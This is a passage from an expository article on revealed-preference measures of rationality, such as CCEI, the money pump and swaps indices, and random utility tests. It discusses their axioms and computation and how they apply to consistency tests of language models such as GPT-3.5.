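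*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) avoids enumerating cycles. In its model, a trader sells the agent every bundle it wants but buys the same bundles in whatever order is cheapest. The paper proves that the trader's maximum profit equals the least amount the agent could have overspent, whatever its utility function. This gives the maximum profit a clear economic meaning, and a linear program can compute it. But the benchmark is stricter than GARP. Someone who buys one loaf at a price of 1 and, after a pay rise, five loaves at a price of 2 spends 11. Buying five loaves at the low price and one at the high price would have cost 7. This measure makes the shopper look exploitable, though the purchases satisfy GARP and merely reflect a higher income.

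### Changing the prices or the purchases

An agent that buys sensibly would swap one good for another at a rate equal to the ratio of their prices. If it would give up more of good 2 for a unit of good 1 than the prices require, it should have bought more of good 1. In *Relaxed Optimization*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) measure how far this first-order condition must be loosened to fit the agent's choices. Their index is the smallest ε for which some utility function keeps the agent's swap rate, divided by the price ratio, between 1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε) at every purchase. They prove that ε is also the smallest misperception of relative prices that would make the choices rational.

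In the example, good 1 costs twice as much as good 2 on day 2. If the agent thought they cost the same, (2, 4) and (4, 2) would seem equally expensive, and any lower perceived ratio would remove the contradiction. The agent has to misjudge the ratio by half, so ε is 0.50. If the second bundle is (4.9, 0.2) instead, the two bundles cost the same at a ratio of 1.31. Mistaking 2 for 1.31 is a smaller error, so ε falls to 0.345. The second agent is closer to rational by this index but further away by the money pump index.

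The index is quick to compute. Afriat's inequalities stay linear when the perceived prices are unknowns, so a linear program can check any trial value of ε, and a binary search finds the smallest value that passes. De Clippel and Rozen also prove that 1 − CCEI never exceeds ε. Even so, in an experiment where 1,182 adults each faced 25 budgets, the two measures ranked 15 percent of all pairs of subjects in opposite orders.

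The most literal distance score keeps prices and incomes fixed and changes the purchases. On day 1 the agent spends 2 on good 1 and 8 on good 2. If it moved 1.33 of that spending from good 2 to good 1, it would buy (3.33, 3.33), which costs exactly 10 on day 2. If it moved any more, the bundle would be unaffordable on day 2 and the contradiction would disappear. The distance to the nearest data set that satisfies GARP is therefore 1.33, or about 7 percent of total spending.

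This minimization is awkward because data sets that satisfy GARP do not form a convex set. The analyst can repair the example by changing day 1 or by changing day 2, but making half of each change leaves the contradiction in place. A program that improves the data step by step can therefore settle on the wrong repair. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, suggests an alternative that is convex. It fits a separate utility function to each purchase and makes these functions as similar as possible. If they can all be identical, the data are rationalizable. (The analyst has to fix a scale for utility first, since shrinking all the numbers towards zero would also shrink the differences.)

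| Index | What the analyst changes | Second bundle (4, 2) | Second bundle (4.9, 0.2) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | All budgets, by one factor | 0.80 | 0.80 | Quick |
| Varian | Each budget, by its own factor | One budget cut by 20% | One budget cut by 20% | NP-hard |
| Houtman-Maks | Purchases dropped | 1 | 1 | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Minimum cost | Revealed preferences removed | 0.10 | 0.10 | NP-hard, often feasible |
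| Money pump | Nothing; it prices the cycles | 0.20 | 0.335 | Mean is NP-hard, sampling is quick |
| First-order condition | Perceived prices | 0.50 | 0.345 | Quick |
| Nearest purchases | Spending moved between goods | 1.33 | 1.33 | Not convex |

Five of the seven indices give both agents the same score, and the other two disagree about which agent is worse.

### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

A CCEI of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, the agent could not have done better on any day while spending 20 percent less. This gives no common-sense cutoff for calling someone irrational, and Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons". Researchers usually report a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20 percent of one's income, but Echenique objects that waste presupposes something the agent could have achieved for less. That can't be utility, because no utility function fits the choices. It can't be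 the bundles either, because the agent who bought (2, 4) and (4.9, 0.2) could have bought them on the opposite days for 13.3 instead of 20, saving a third of the money rather than a fifth.

The CCEI can also mislead when used to rank agents. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who share the same two conflicting preferences. Alice follows one of them in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. The Houtman-Maks index separates them, because dropping one purchase makes Alice consistent, while Bob requires dropping five. In another example with four goods, the agent with the more unstable preferences gets the higher CCEI, and Echenique says Varian's index and the money pump index have the same problem in that example.

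The dependence on budgets may be the bigger concern for anyone comparing AI models. In one of Echenique's examples, an agent with two conflicting preferences scores 0.2 on one pair of budgets and shows no violation on another. The two pairs differ only in which goods are cheap, so random choosers would do equally well on both, and Bronars's power calculation would not reveal that the second pair was easier for this agent. Scores from two models are comparable only if both faced the same budgets.

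Andrews still proposes 1 − CCEI as a measure for AI models, and accepts that the problems of interpretation are inherent in it. Its advantage is that it changes smoothly with the agent's choices, whereas the money pump index can jump. If the second bundle in our example moves along its budget line towards (3.33, 3.33), the money pump index falls gradually to 0.10 and then drops straight to zero, because the bundle is no longer affordable on day 1.

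At exactly (3.33, 3.33), the CCEI is 1 even though the choices violate GARP. They violate it because the bundle costs exactly 10 on day 1 and (2, 4) costs 8 on day 2, but any e below 1 removes the day 1 preference. Andrews shows how to design the test to avoid such cases. The evaluator draws each day's prices independently from a continuous distribution and either fixes the income or draws it independently of the prices. The model must spend its whole budget, and each choice may depend only on that day's prices and income. Under these conditions, with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 exactly when the data satisfy GARP.

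The prices at which one day's bundle costs exactly another day's income form a thin slice of all possible prices, so a continuous draw has zero probability of landing on it. Every link in a cycle is therefore strict, and the cycle survives some reduction in the budgets, which puts the CCEI below 1. In practice, this requires using fresh sessions and avoiding round prices, and it rules out adaptive designs in which each new budget makes the previous bundle exactly affordable.

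Andrews extends the approach to choices under uncertainty. The model divides a budget among securities that each pay out in one state of the world, such as rain or sun. Satisfying GARP is no longer enough, because one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money must explain every portfolio. Echenique and Saito found the exact condition for this in 2015. The analyst pairs larger payoffs with smaller ones so that each state and each observation appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. The unknown probabilities then cancel out, and the product of the larger payoffs' prices must not exceed the product of the smaller payoffs' prices.

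If we read our example as bets on rain and sun, then on both days the agent buys 4 units of the security that costs 2 and 2 units of the one that costs 1. The products are 4 and 1, so the agent fails the test. To turn the test into a score, Andrews counts a pair only if e times the larger payoff exceeds the smaller one, and takes the highest e at which the data pass. The score here is 0.5, and with (4.9, 0.2) it falls to 0.41. The score equals 1 exactly when the data pass, whatever prices the evaluator draws. Andrews found no study that had applied such a test to a language model.

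### GPT-3.5 near the ceiling

The best-known budget test of a language model, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, is now mainly of historical interest. They had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The test had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in all.

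In every version, the mean CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999, and between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs contained no violation of GARP. The people who did the same tasks had mean CCEIs between 0.963 and 0.985. The test could detect random choice, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

Scores this high leave little room to rank models, since a model that never violated GARP would beat GPT-3.5's mean by at most 0.003. An agent that always spends half its points on each good would also get a perfect score, because its choices fit a particular stable utility function. The estimates by Chen and colleagues imply that GPT-3.5 shifted spending towards the cheaper good, but the CCEI alone could not have distinguished this from always splitting the points evenly.

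The model's scores fell when the researchers changed the format. Quoting prices as points per unit instead of units per point reduced the mean CCEI to between 0.70 and 0.90, although the budgets were the same. Offering 11 bundles from the budget line, instead of letting the model divide the points freely, reduced it to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model reused phrases common in its training text, such as ones about an equal split when the prices looked unfamiliar.

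### Moral trade-offs with a random benchmark

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a harder test and added a benchmark for the CCEI. In October 2024 he asked 39 models to rate five moral statements from 0 to 5, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. After one unconstrained round, each model faced 160 rounds with constraints that work like budgets. In one round, twice the first rating plus the other four had to add up to 12, so agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with another. In other rounds, the trade-off was reversed for some statements. Models often got the arithmetic wrong, so Seror had them choose from a list of 100 permitted combinations.

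A short list may leave out the combination that a consistent agent would want, so even a consistent agent could violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated agents that picked at random from the same lists. This partly answers Echenique's objection, because the result is a percentile instead of a number without a scale. The comparison can also be used to detect models that always choose the first option, because the options are in random order and such a model does no better than chance.

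Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95 percent of the random agents, and two of those beat at least 99 percent. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have reached the 95 percent mark by luck. Some of the seven probably have fairly stable preferences, but this test can't show which. The seven include Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, while many larger models fell short of the 95 percent mark. At the 10 percent significance level, 30 models were still indistinguishable from random choosers.

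### More goods and newer models

There is little evidence on newer models. In August 2026, the only budget tests of language models that Andrews listed were by Chen and colleagues, Seror, and Wen (2025). Wen found that models satisfied GARP much less often when told to act as an expert, such as a biotechnologist or economist. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Buchanan and Foster's 2026 experiment covered newer models, but it used pairs of investments instead of budgets.

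Andrews expects richer settings to be more revealing because collecting many answers from a model is cheap, but adding goods without adding budgets would make them less revealing. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of budgets, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A cycle requires at least one bundle to be affordable at prices that are higher on average than those the agent paid, so the agent must have concentrated its spending on goods that would still have been cheap at those prices. This happens easily by chance with two goods, but with twenty, random spending is spread over so many goods that the price differences average out.

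The effect is large at realistic numbers of goods and budgets. With 20 goods and 25 budgets from a common experimental design, 60 percent of random choosers satisfy GARP. When prices vary as much as they do in supermarkets, 95 percent satisfy it even with 50 budgets. A high CCEI in a simulated supermarket would therefore be weak evidence of consistency.

Adding budgets makes the test better at detecting random choice, but only slowly. Similar relative prices also help because they make the budget lines cross more often. The test can also require preferences to be consistent within groups of goods. With 24 goods and 10 budgets, practically all random choosers satisfy GARP, but at most 7 percent also satisfy it within six groups of four goods. However, a model could fail this stricter test while maximizing a stable utility function.

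A sensible next test would use three to five goods and far more than 50 budgets. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) analyses a smaller experiment with people, in which each subject divided 50 budgets among three securities without knowing the probabilities of two of the three states. Researchers can use the answers to test whether the subject has consistent beliefs as well as whether the choices satisfy GARP. Crawford and Tian simulated at most 50 budgets, so it is unknown how much power a model's thousands of answers would restore in larger settings.

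## Measuring distance when options come in lists

Most questions put to AI models offer a list of options without prices, such as which applicant to interview or which film to recommend. Contradictions between these choices can't be measured in money, so a distance score has to count something else.

The distance we measure depends heavily on what we count, as three agents show. All three pick x over y, x over z and y over z when offered pairs, but each picks a different option from the full menu of x, y and z. We call them the x-agent, the y-agent and the z-agent after that pick. The x-agent follows the ranking x, y, z. The other two violate alpha, because each picks an option from the full menu that it rejected in a pair.

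### Comparing two agents menu by menu

Christian Klamler proposed the simplest measure in 2008. For each menu, count the options that one agent picks and the other does not, then add up the counts over all menus. The distance between two choice rules C and C′ is

d(C, C′) = Σ_S |C(S) Δ C′(S)|,

where S runs over the menus and Δ, the symmetric difference, keeps the options that belong to exactly one of the two sets. Two different single answers to a menu are therefore 2 apart.

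Carpentiere and colleagues define an agent's degree of irrationality as its distance to the nearest rationalizable choice rule. The x-agent scores 0. The y-agent and the z-agent each differ from the x-agent on one menu, and no rationalizable rule is closer to either of them. Both therefore score 2, even though one picks the second best of three options and the other picks the worst.

Klamler argued for the metric by claiming that it alone satisfies five axioms:

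- If one agent's picks lie between those of two others on every menu, the two shorter distances add up to the longer one, and otherwise they do not.
- Relabelling the options makes no difference.
- Menus on which two agents agree do not affect the distance between them.
- Adding the same options to both agents' picks from a menu leaves the distance unchanged.
- The smallest distance between two different agents is 1.

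*Christian Klamler's "A distance measure for choice functions"* (Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson, 2024) shows with two counterexamples that the claim is false. First, the metric violates the fourth axiom. If one agent picks a and b from a menu of four options and another picks c and d, they are 4 apart. If both agents also pick b and c, the distance falls to 2, because they now differ only on a and d. Second, other metrics satisfy the remaining axioms, such as those that multiply the count for each menu by a whole number that depends on the menu's size, as long as one of these weights is 1.

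To repair the theorem, they require the smallest possible disagreement on each menu to count as 1, which makes the fourth axiom unnecessary. Their note omits the proof, but the main step is short. Let T be a set of picks from some menu, and let a and b be two more options on it. We can get from T to T plus both options by adding either one first, and by the first axiom the two routes are equally long. We can also get from "T plus a" to "T plus b" through either T or T plus both, and these two routes are equally long too. Together, these equations imply that adding b moves us the same distance whether or not a is already there. Relabelling makes this distance the same for every option, and the new axiom sets it to 1.

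The correction shows that weighting all menus equally is an assumption. The other axioms do not require a disagreement about a pair of options to count as much as one about a list of 18.

### Carrying each answer down to smaller menus

Carpentiere and colleagues wanted a metric that would place the z-agent further from rational than the y-agent. For each menu A, their refinement takes the agent's pick from A and imposes it on every smaller menu within A that contains it. The agent's choices from smaller menus that do not contain the pick stay the same. They call the result the rational localization of the choice at A. The refined distance between two agents is the sum, over all menus A, of Klamler's distance between their localizations at A.

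For our three agents, localizing at a pair changes nothing. Localizing at the full menu gives these answers:

| Agent | {x, y} | {x, z} | {y, z} | {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-agent | x | x | y | x |
| y-agent | y | x | y | y |
| z-agent | x | z | z | z |

The y-agent now differs from the x-agent on two menus, and the z-agent differs from the x-agent on three, so their distances from the x-agent are 4 and 6. Picking z changes more answers because z had lost in two pairs and y in only one.

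The scores are lower than this, because the x-agent is not the nearest rational agent to the y-agent or the z-agent. An agent with the ranking y, x, z has the same localization at the full menu as the y-agent and differs from it only on the pair {x, y}, so the y-agent's score is 2. The z-agent is closest to an agent for whom z beats x, x beats y, and neither y nor z beats the other. That agent differs from the z-agent by 2 on {x, z}, where it picks z, and by 1 on {y, z}, where it accepts both options, so the z-agent's score is 3.

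In both cases the nearest rational agent agrees with the answer to the full menu and disagrees with answers to pairs. This fits poorly with the argument for the refinement, which rests on the assumption that the pairs reveal the agent's true ranking and that its choice from the full menu is the mistake. The score of 3 also depends on allowing preferences that leave y and z unranked. If only strict rankings count as rational, the nearest one to the z-agent is z, x, y at a distance of 4, and the three scores are 0, 2 and 4.

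Carpentiere and colleagues give a larger example with four options, in which agents may pick several at once. The rational agent prefers x to z and w, and prefers both y and z to w. Three other agents make the same choices as the rational agent except from {x, y, z} and the full menu. Klamler's metric gives all three a score of 4, while their refined scores are 6, 16 and 19. Carpentiere and colleagues rank the severity of the mistakes in the same order. The agent with 6 picks better-ranked options than the one with 16, and the agent with 19 makes a particularly strange choice from the full menu.

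In a variant of the score, some rational agents count as more desirable than others. The distance to each one is multiplied by a weight, which is lowest for full rankings with ties and highest for intransitive preferences. With weights from 0.6 to 1.4, the three scores become 5.4, 12 and 13.2, which are 0.6 times the distances to the nearest full rankings (9, 20 and 22). With a flatter set from 0.8 to 1.1, the scores become 6.6, 16 and 17.6. The first agent's score is now 1.1 times a distance of 6, so its nearest rational agent after weighting no longer has a full ranking. The weights therefore affect both the score and which preference the analyst attributes to the agent.

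The refinement treats confusing two lesser options as much worse than confusing the top two, and it is hard to see why it should. Suppose an agent has a strict ranking of four options and makes a single mistake, on a pair. If it confuses its two favourites, it is 2 away from its own ranking. If it confuses its second and third favourites, it is 6 away. This happens because the agent's favourite wins every larger menu that contains it. If the favourite is in the pair, localization corrects the mistake. If not, localization keeps the wrong answer and counts it again for each larger menu that contains both the pair and the favourite. With 18 options, the two distances are 2 and 65,538.

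The refined metric has no axiomatic characterization that might justify this. It violates the first, third and fourth of Klamler's axioms, and Carpentiere and colleagues leave open which axioms would uniquely characterize it. They worked with constructed examples and did not apply the metric to AI data. They revised the preprint in March 2023 and removed the correction of Klamler from its abstract. As of August 2025, the catalogue EconPapers listed no journal version.

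### Counting the better options passed over

The Houtman-Maks index also applies directly to lists. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) defines it as the smallest number of menus that must be removed for the remaining choices to be rational. Removing the full menu is enough for both the y-agent and the z-agent, so each scores 1. Chen and colleagues computed both this index and the CCEI for GPT-3.5, but for choices from budgets rather than lists.

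The swaps index also takes into account how bad each mistake was. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) introduced it in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*. For a given ranking P, they look at each answer and count the options on the menu that P places above the one the agent picked. These are the options that would have to swap places with the pick to make it the best available. They weight each count by how often the answer occurs and choose the ranking with the lowest total:

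I(f) = min_P Σ_(A,a) f(A, a) · |{x in A : x P a}|,

where f(A, a) is the share of all observations in which the agent faced menu A and picked a.

Under the ranking x, y, z, the y-agent passes over one better option and the z-agent passes over two. No other ranking gives a lower total, so the agents' unweighted scores are 1 and 2 swaps. If the four menus occur equally often, f gives each a weight of a quarter, and the agents' index values are 0.25 and 0.5.

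Apesteguia and Ballester prove that seven axioms determine the index up to a constant factor. Several are routine, requiring the index to change continuously with the data, equal zero exactly when the data are rationalizable, and not depend on the names of the options. For a small mistake on a menu, the order of the options outside that menu must not matter. Combining two data sets cannot make them less inconsistent than they were on average. Finally, each possible ranking has its own group of data sets, and the index must be linear within each group.

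The remaining axiom, disjoint composition, separates the swaps index from Houtman-Maks. It requires a mistake on one menu to count the same as the mistakes that result from splitting that menu into two that share only the chosen option. For example, picking z from {x, y, z} must be as bad as picking z from both {x, z} and {y, z}. Houtman-Maks violates this because it counts the menus that must be dropped, which is one in the first case and two in the second.

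Some evaluators will not accept all seven axioms. Under the axiom that names don't matter, confusing two brands of coffee is as serious as confusing a safe dose with a lethal one if the options in each pair are equally far apart in the ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester also characterize a version without this axiom.

### The ranking that comes with the score

The minimization produces a number for how consistent a model is and a ranking that helps show what the model prefers. With one answer per menu, several rankings can tie. The y-agent is equally close to (x, y, z) and (y, x, z), and the z-agent has three nearest rankings, two with x first and one with z first. Ties almost always disappear when some answers are more frequent than others, as is usually the case when a model answers each question many times.

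Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the index finds the agent's true ranking if, for any two options, the agent picks the better one at least as often as the worse one in total across all menus that contain both. If the data include a menu of just those two options, the agent must pick the better one strictly more often in total. If every menu occurs in the data, the true ranking is the only minimizer.

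The proof resembles sorting a list. Any wrong ranking contains two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Swapping them changes the count only for menus that contain both, and only when the agent picked one of the two. Since the agent picked the better one at least as often as the worse one, the swap cannot raise the count. Repeating this step leads to the true ranking.

The condition holds for three common models of error. The first is the single-utility noise model. The second is the tremble model, in which the agent occasionally overlooks the best option. The third is the choice control model, in which the agent accepts some mistakes because controlling its choices takes effort.

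Houtman-Maks can find a different ranking from the swaps index when the condition holds. Suppose x always wins its pairs, and we ask about {y, z} and {x, y, z} 100 times each. From the pair, the agent picks y 45 times and z 55 times. From the full menu, it picks x 60 times, y 30 times and z 10 times. When both y and z are available, it therefore picks y 75 times and z 65 times. The agent passes over 105 better options under the ranking x, y, z and 115 under x, z, y, so the swaps index places y above z. But Houtman-Maks places z above y, because that ranking requires dropping 85 answers instead of 95.

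This difference matters less if the agent follows one of the three error models. In all three, the agent chooses the best option from every menu more often than any other option, so with enough data Houtman-Maks would find the same ranking. The swaps index has an advantage when there are few answers or when some menus affect the agent in unusual ways, because it also uses information about the runner-up.

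Neither index can recover preferences from every kind of behaviour. If an agent often fails to notice a good option, it will rarely pick that option, and either index will rank the option too low. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest prefers larger slices of cake but politely takes the second largest. If there are three slices of different sizes, the guest takes the smaller one when offered any two and the middle one when offered all three. The swaps index is only one, but both of the nearest rankings put the largest slice last.

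Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, make the related criticism that an agent's score on the index can get worse as it makes more rational decisions. In their model, an agent sometimes deliberates and picks the best option, and otherwise chooses on instinct. Suppose that it prefers x to y on reflection but picks y nine times in ten on instinct. If it deliberates 10 percent of the time, it picks x in 19 percent of cases, and the index for this pair is 0.19. If it deliberates 40 percent of the time, it picks x in 46 percent of cases, and the index rises to 0.46, a worse score. This happens because the index measures how closely the choices follow some ranking, which need not be the one the agent would endorse.

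An evaluator may want to compare the rankings obtained from two models. Nishimura and Ok, in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022), apply Klamler's sum to the choices that each preference implies. Swapping the top two of 18 options changes the choice from 65,536 menus, while swapping the bottom two changes it from only one. The older Kemeny distance counts the pairs that two rankings order differently, so it treats both swaps alike. The difference matters to someone delegating purchases, who cares about the top of the ranking.

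### Counting violations or counting rankings

Some scores use a simpler count instead of a distance. Ambrus and Rozen (2014), in a paper on agents with several selves, count violations of a consistency axiom. The score depends on what counts as one violation. The y-agent's choice from the full menu contradicts its choice from one two-option menu, and the z-agent's contradicts its choices from two. Counting every contradictory pair of menus gives the y-agent a score of 1 and the z-agent a score of 2, but counting only the larger menus involved gives both a score of 1, because the full menu is counted once.

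When some questions are asked more often than others, the count can also rank mistakes in the wrong order. Following an example by Apesteguia and Ballester, suppose an agent prefers x to y and y to z, and answers accordingly. Of the questions, 70 percent offer {x, y} and 10 percent offer each of the other three menus. Mistakenly picking y from the full menu contradicts 80 percent of these answers, while mistakenly picking z contradicts only 30 percent. By the count, picking y is the worse mistake, even though the agent prefers y to z, because {x, y} was asked so often.

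*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) counts the rankings needed to explain an agent's choices, where each choice must be the best available option under at least one ranking. A diner who chooses chicken over steak, but steak when frog's legs are also on the menu, needs two rankings. The frog's legs may be a sign of a good kitchen, in which case the diner uses one ranking for good restaurants and another for bad ones.

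For N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the agent's choices. Let b be an option that the agent does not pick from the full menu. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the agent picks something other than b, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the agent picks b, some option must be missing from the menu, and b is the best available option in the ranking that puts the missing option first.

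The problem with this measure is that nearly all choice functions need the full N − 1 rankings. With fewer rankings, at least two options do not come first in any of them. One of these two is then never chosen from any menu in a large family. The number of menus in that family grows exponentially with N, so very few choice functions avoid choosing that option from all of them. Kalai and colleagues derive a bound under which fewer than one in 10^27 choice functions on 24 options need fewer than 23 rankings. With three options, every choice function that does not follow a single ranking needs exactly two.

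Real models don't choose at random from all possible choice functions, so their counts may vary more than this suggests. But the count doesn't reflect how many answers each ranking explains. An agent that makes one mistake needs a second ranking, and so does an agent that changes its mind on half the menus. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the method is crude.

| Score | x-agent | y-agent | z-agent |
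|---|---|---|---|
| Klamler's metric | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Refined metric | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Swaps index, in raw swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Houtman-Maks index | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contradictory pairs of menus | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rankings needed | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### Refusals

If a refusal counts as an empty choice, as in the theory of Carpentiere and colleagues, its distance from any single answer is 1 under Klamler's metric. Two different single answers are 2 apart. The z-agent's score would therefore fall from 2 to 1 if it refused to choose from the full menu instead of picking z.

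This treatment can be too lenient because alpha and gamma restrict only what an agent picks. A model that refuses every question satisfies both axioms. A model that picks x over y, y over z and z over x also satisfies them if it refuses when offered all three, even though a trader could take its money by offering two options at a time.

Alternatively, the evaluator can add "none of these" to every menu as an ordinary option. The swaps index requires something like this, since its formula uses a pick from each menu. The cyclic model then fails, and at least two of its four answers must be removed before a ranking fits. But this approach can also penalize sensible refusals. Suppose a model would save either of two patients rather than a painting but will not choose between the patients. Its refusals satisfy both axioms if they are treated as empty choices, but if they are treated as picks of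 "none of these", they contradict its willingness to save each patient over the painting. Whichever method evaluators use, they should report the refusal rate separately.

### Missing menus and long lists

The number of possible menus roughly doubles with each additional option, so even the watch experiment by Chang and colleagues covered only about 3 percent of them.

Klamler's metric, Houtman-Maks and the swaps index can be computed from only the menus the evaluator asked about. If an agent always gives the same answer to the same menu, the raw total from some of the menus is a lower bound on the total from all of them. The evaluator must not record an unasked menu as a refusal. The refined metric needs every menu, because localization falls back on the answers to smaller menus. Comparing two agents on 18 options takes about 387 million steps, one for each pairing of a menu with a menu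 inside it.

Finding the smallest number of rankings that can explain an agent's choices is also harder when some menus are missing. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, prove that the problem is then NP-complete. If the agent gives a single answer to every menu, the time needed grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in the size of the data, although the data grow exponentially with the number of options.

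A program can find the nearest ranking of 18 options without checking all 6.4 quadrillion possible rankings, by building the ranking from the top down. For both the swaps index and Houtman-Maks, the amount that the next option adds to the index depends on which options are above it but not on their order. The program therefore has to store only the best arrangement of each set of options, and there are 262,144 sets.

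For longer lists, an integer program can compute the swaps index. Each pair of options gets a variable that is 1 if the first ranks above the second and 0 otherwise, and constraints on every triple rule out cycles. The program's only input is how often the agent picked each option when each other option was available. For 18 options that is 306 numbers, regardless of how many answers they summarize. The worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of options, but not with the number of times the evaluator asks each question.

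## Random utility as the standard of rationality

The swaps index counts every answer that departs from the best-fitting ranking as a mistake. If a model picks x from {x, y} in 73 percent of runs, the other 27 percent count as mistakes, even if it has no strong preference between the two. Random utility theory is a more tolerant benchmark because it lets answers vary from run to run and restricts only how the choice frequencies on different menus relate to one another.

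In a random utility model, the agent draws a ranking from a fixed probability distribution each time it answers, and picks the highest-ranked available option. Write p(a, A) for the probability that the agent picks option a from menu A. The data belong to the benchmark if there is a single distribution over rankings for which every p(a, A) equals the probability of drawing a ranking that puts a above everything else in A. The distribution must be the same for every menu, because a separate distribution for each menu could produce any frequencies.

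Economists developed the random utility model for populations in which each shopper has a fixed ranking of the options and the analyst doesn't know which shopper will walk in. When they apply it to an AI system, each run takes the place of a shopper.

### Falmagne's theorem

A long list has too many rankings for anyone to search for the distribution directly. Block and Marschak found conditions in 1960 that the probabilities must satisfy, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that the full set of these conditions is also sufficient. For an option a and a menu T that contains it, the Block-Marschak polynomial is

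q(a, T) = Σ_(U ⊇ T) (−1)^|U∖T| p(a, U),

where U runs over T and all larger menus that contain it. Despite the name, the formula only adds and subtracts probabilities. It starts with the probability that a is the best option in T. It subtracts the cases in which a also beats an option outside T, adds back those in which it beats two, and so on. In a random utility model, what remains is the probability that a ranks above everything else in T and below everything outside T. A probability can't be negative, so every q(a, T) must be at least zero. By Falmagne's theorem, the data belong to the benchmark if and only if this holds for every a and T.

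A later proof by Samuel Fiorini, which Carpentiere and colleagues recommend, uses flows through a network to show why the conditions are sufficient. The network starts at the full list of options, and each step removes one option until none are left. The amount flowing along the step that removes a from T is q(a, T). Because the choice probabilities for each menu add up to 1, the flow into each set of options equals the flow out of it, and one unit flows through the whole network. If no step carries a negative amount, we can split the flow into complete routes from the full list to the empty one. The order in which a route removes the options is a ranking, and the share of the flow that takes the route is the probability of that ranking.

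With 18 options there are about 2.4 million polynomials, which a computer can check easily. But they require the frequencies for every possible menu.

### Conditions for three options

With three options, the polynomials for the full menu are just the probabilities of the picks. The polynomials for pairs give six conditions of the form

p(x, {x, y}) ≥ p(x, {x, y, z}),

which means that adding z cannot make x more likely. Economists call this regularity. The remaining three have the form

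1 − p(x, {x, y}) − p(x, {x, z}) + p(x, {x, y, z}) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the probability that x ranks last. If x is last, either y or z is second, and the polynomials for pairs give the probabilities of those two cases. The last three conditions therefore follow from the first six, and regularity alone is enough.

Regularity also limits how strongly the choices from pairs can cycle:

p(x over y) + p(y over z) + p(z over x) ≤ 2.

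Any ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of these three comparisons, so the sum must lie between 1 and 2. If the evaluator asks only about the three pairs, a sum within these limits is enough to pass. For example, an agent that makes each of the three choices in 65 percent of runs has a sum of 1.95 and passes, but one that makes each in 70 percent has a sum of 2.1 and fails.

### A majority cycle inside the benchmark

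Suppose an agent draws each of the rankings (x, y, z), (y, z, x) and (z, x, y) with probability one third, a mixture that the Marquis de Condorcet made famous in voting theory. Two of the three rankings put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x, so the agent makes each of these choices in two thirds of runs and its majority choices form a cycle. The three probabilities sum to exactly 2, the largest sum the benchmark allows, so the agent still meets it. From the full menu, the agent picks each option equally often.

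The Condorcet agent satisfies the random utility benchmark, but an evaluator who asks it about each pair once, in separate runs, will see a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one third. The probability is one quarter for an agent that answers by flipping a fair coin, so the Condorcet agent fails this transitivity test more often than the random one.

A trader can also run the money pump on this agent by repeating each offer until it accepts. If the fee is too small to affect the choice, the trader needs 4.5 offers on average to collect three fees and return the agent to where it started.

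Something like this happens with people. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid examined repeated choices by 26 subjects in two earlier experiments. Four subjects violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires majority choices to be transitive, but their choices were still consistent with random utility.

### What a distance of zero allows

Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, describes the benchmark geometrically. Each ranking is a point whose coordinates are its choices from every menu, and the benchmark is the set of all weighted averages of these points. The benchmark is therefore convex, meaning that any average of two members is also a member. Because of this, exactly one member is nearest to the data in Euclidean distance, and every step straight towards it brings the data closer to the benchmark. Minimization was less well behaved for purchases,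 where averaging two repairs could leave the contradiction in place.

But convexity also matters for pooled data, because agents can disagree completely and still have an average inside the benchmark. For example, giving every ranking the same probability produces uniform random choice, so the random chooser that economists use to check whether a test has any power is at distance zero from the benchmark.

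Random answers can also hide a systematic fault. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) considers an agent that draws a ranking uniformly at random in six sevenths of runs. In the remaining runs, it picks steak over chicken, but picks chicken when frogs' legs are also on the menu. Overall, it picks chicken in three sevenths of runs from either menu, so regularity just holds. The paper shows that with this much uniform randomness, the remaining seventh of runs could follow any pattern without taking the data outside the benchmark.

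The nearest member is also less informative than the ranking that comes with the swaps index, because different distributions over rankings can produce the same choice probabilities. In an example from Caliari and Petri with four options, the agent uses the ranking (a, b, c, d) a quarter of the time and (b, a, d, c) the rest of the time. Its choice probabilities would be the same if it used (a, b, d, c) a quarter of the time, (b, a, c, d) a quarter of the time, and (b, a, d, c) half the time.

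### Adding up the negative polynomials

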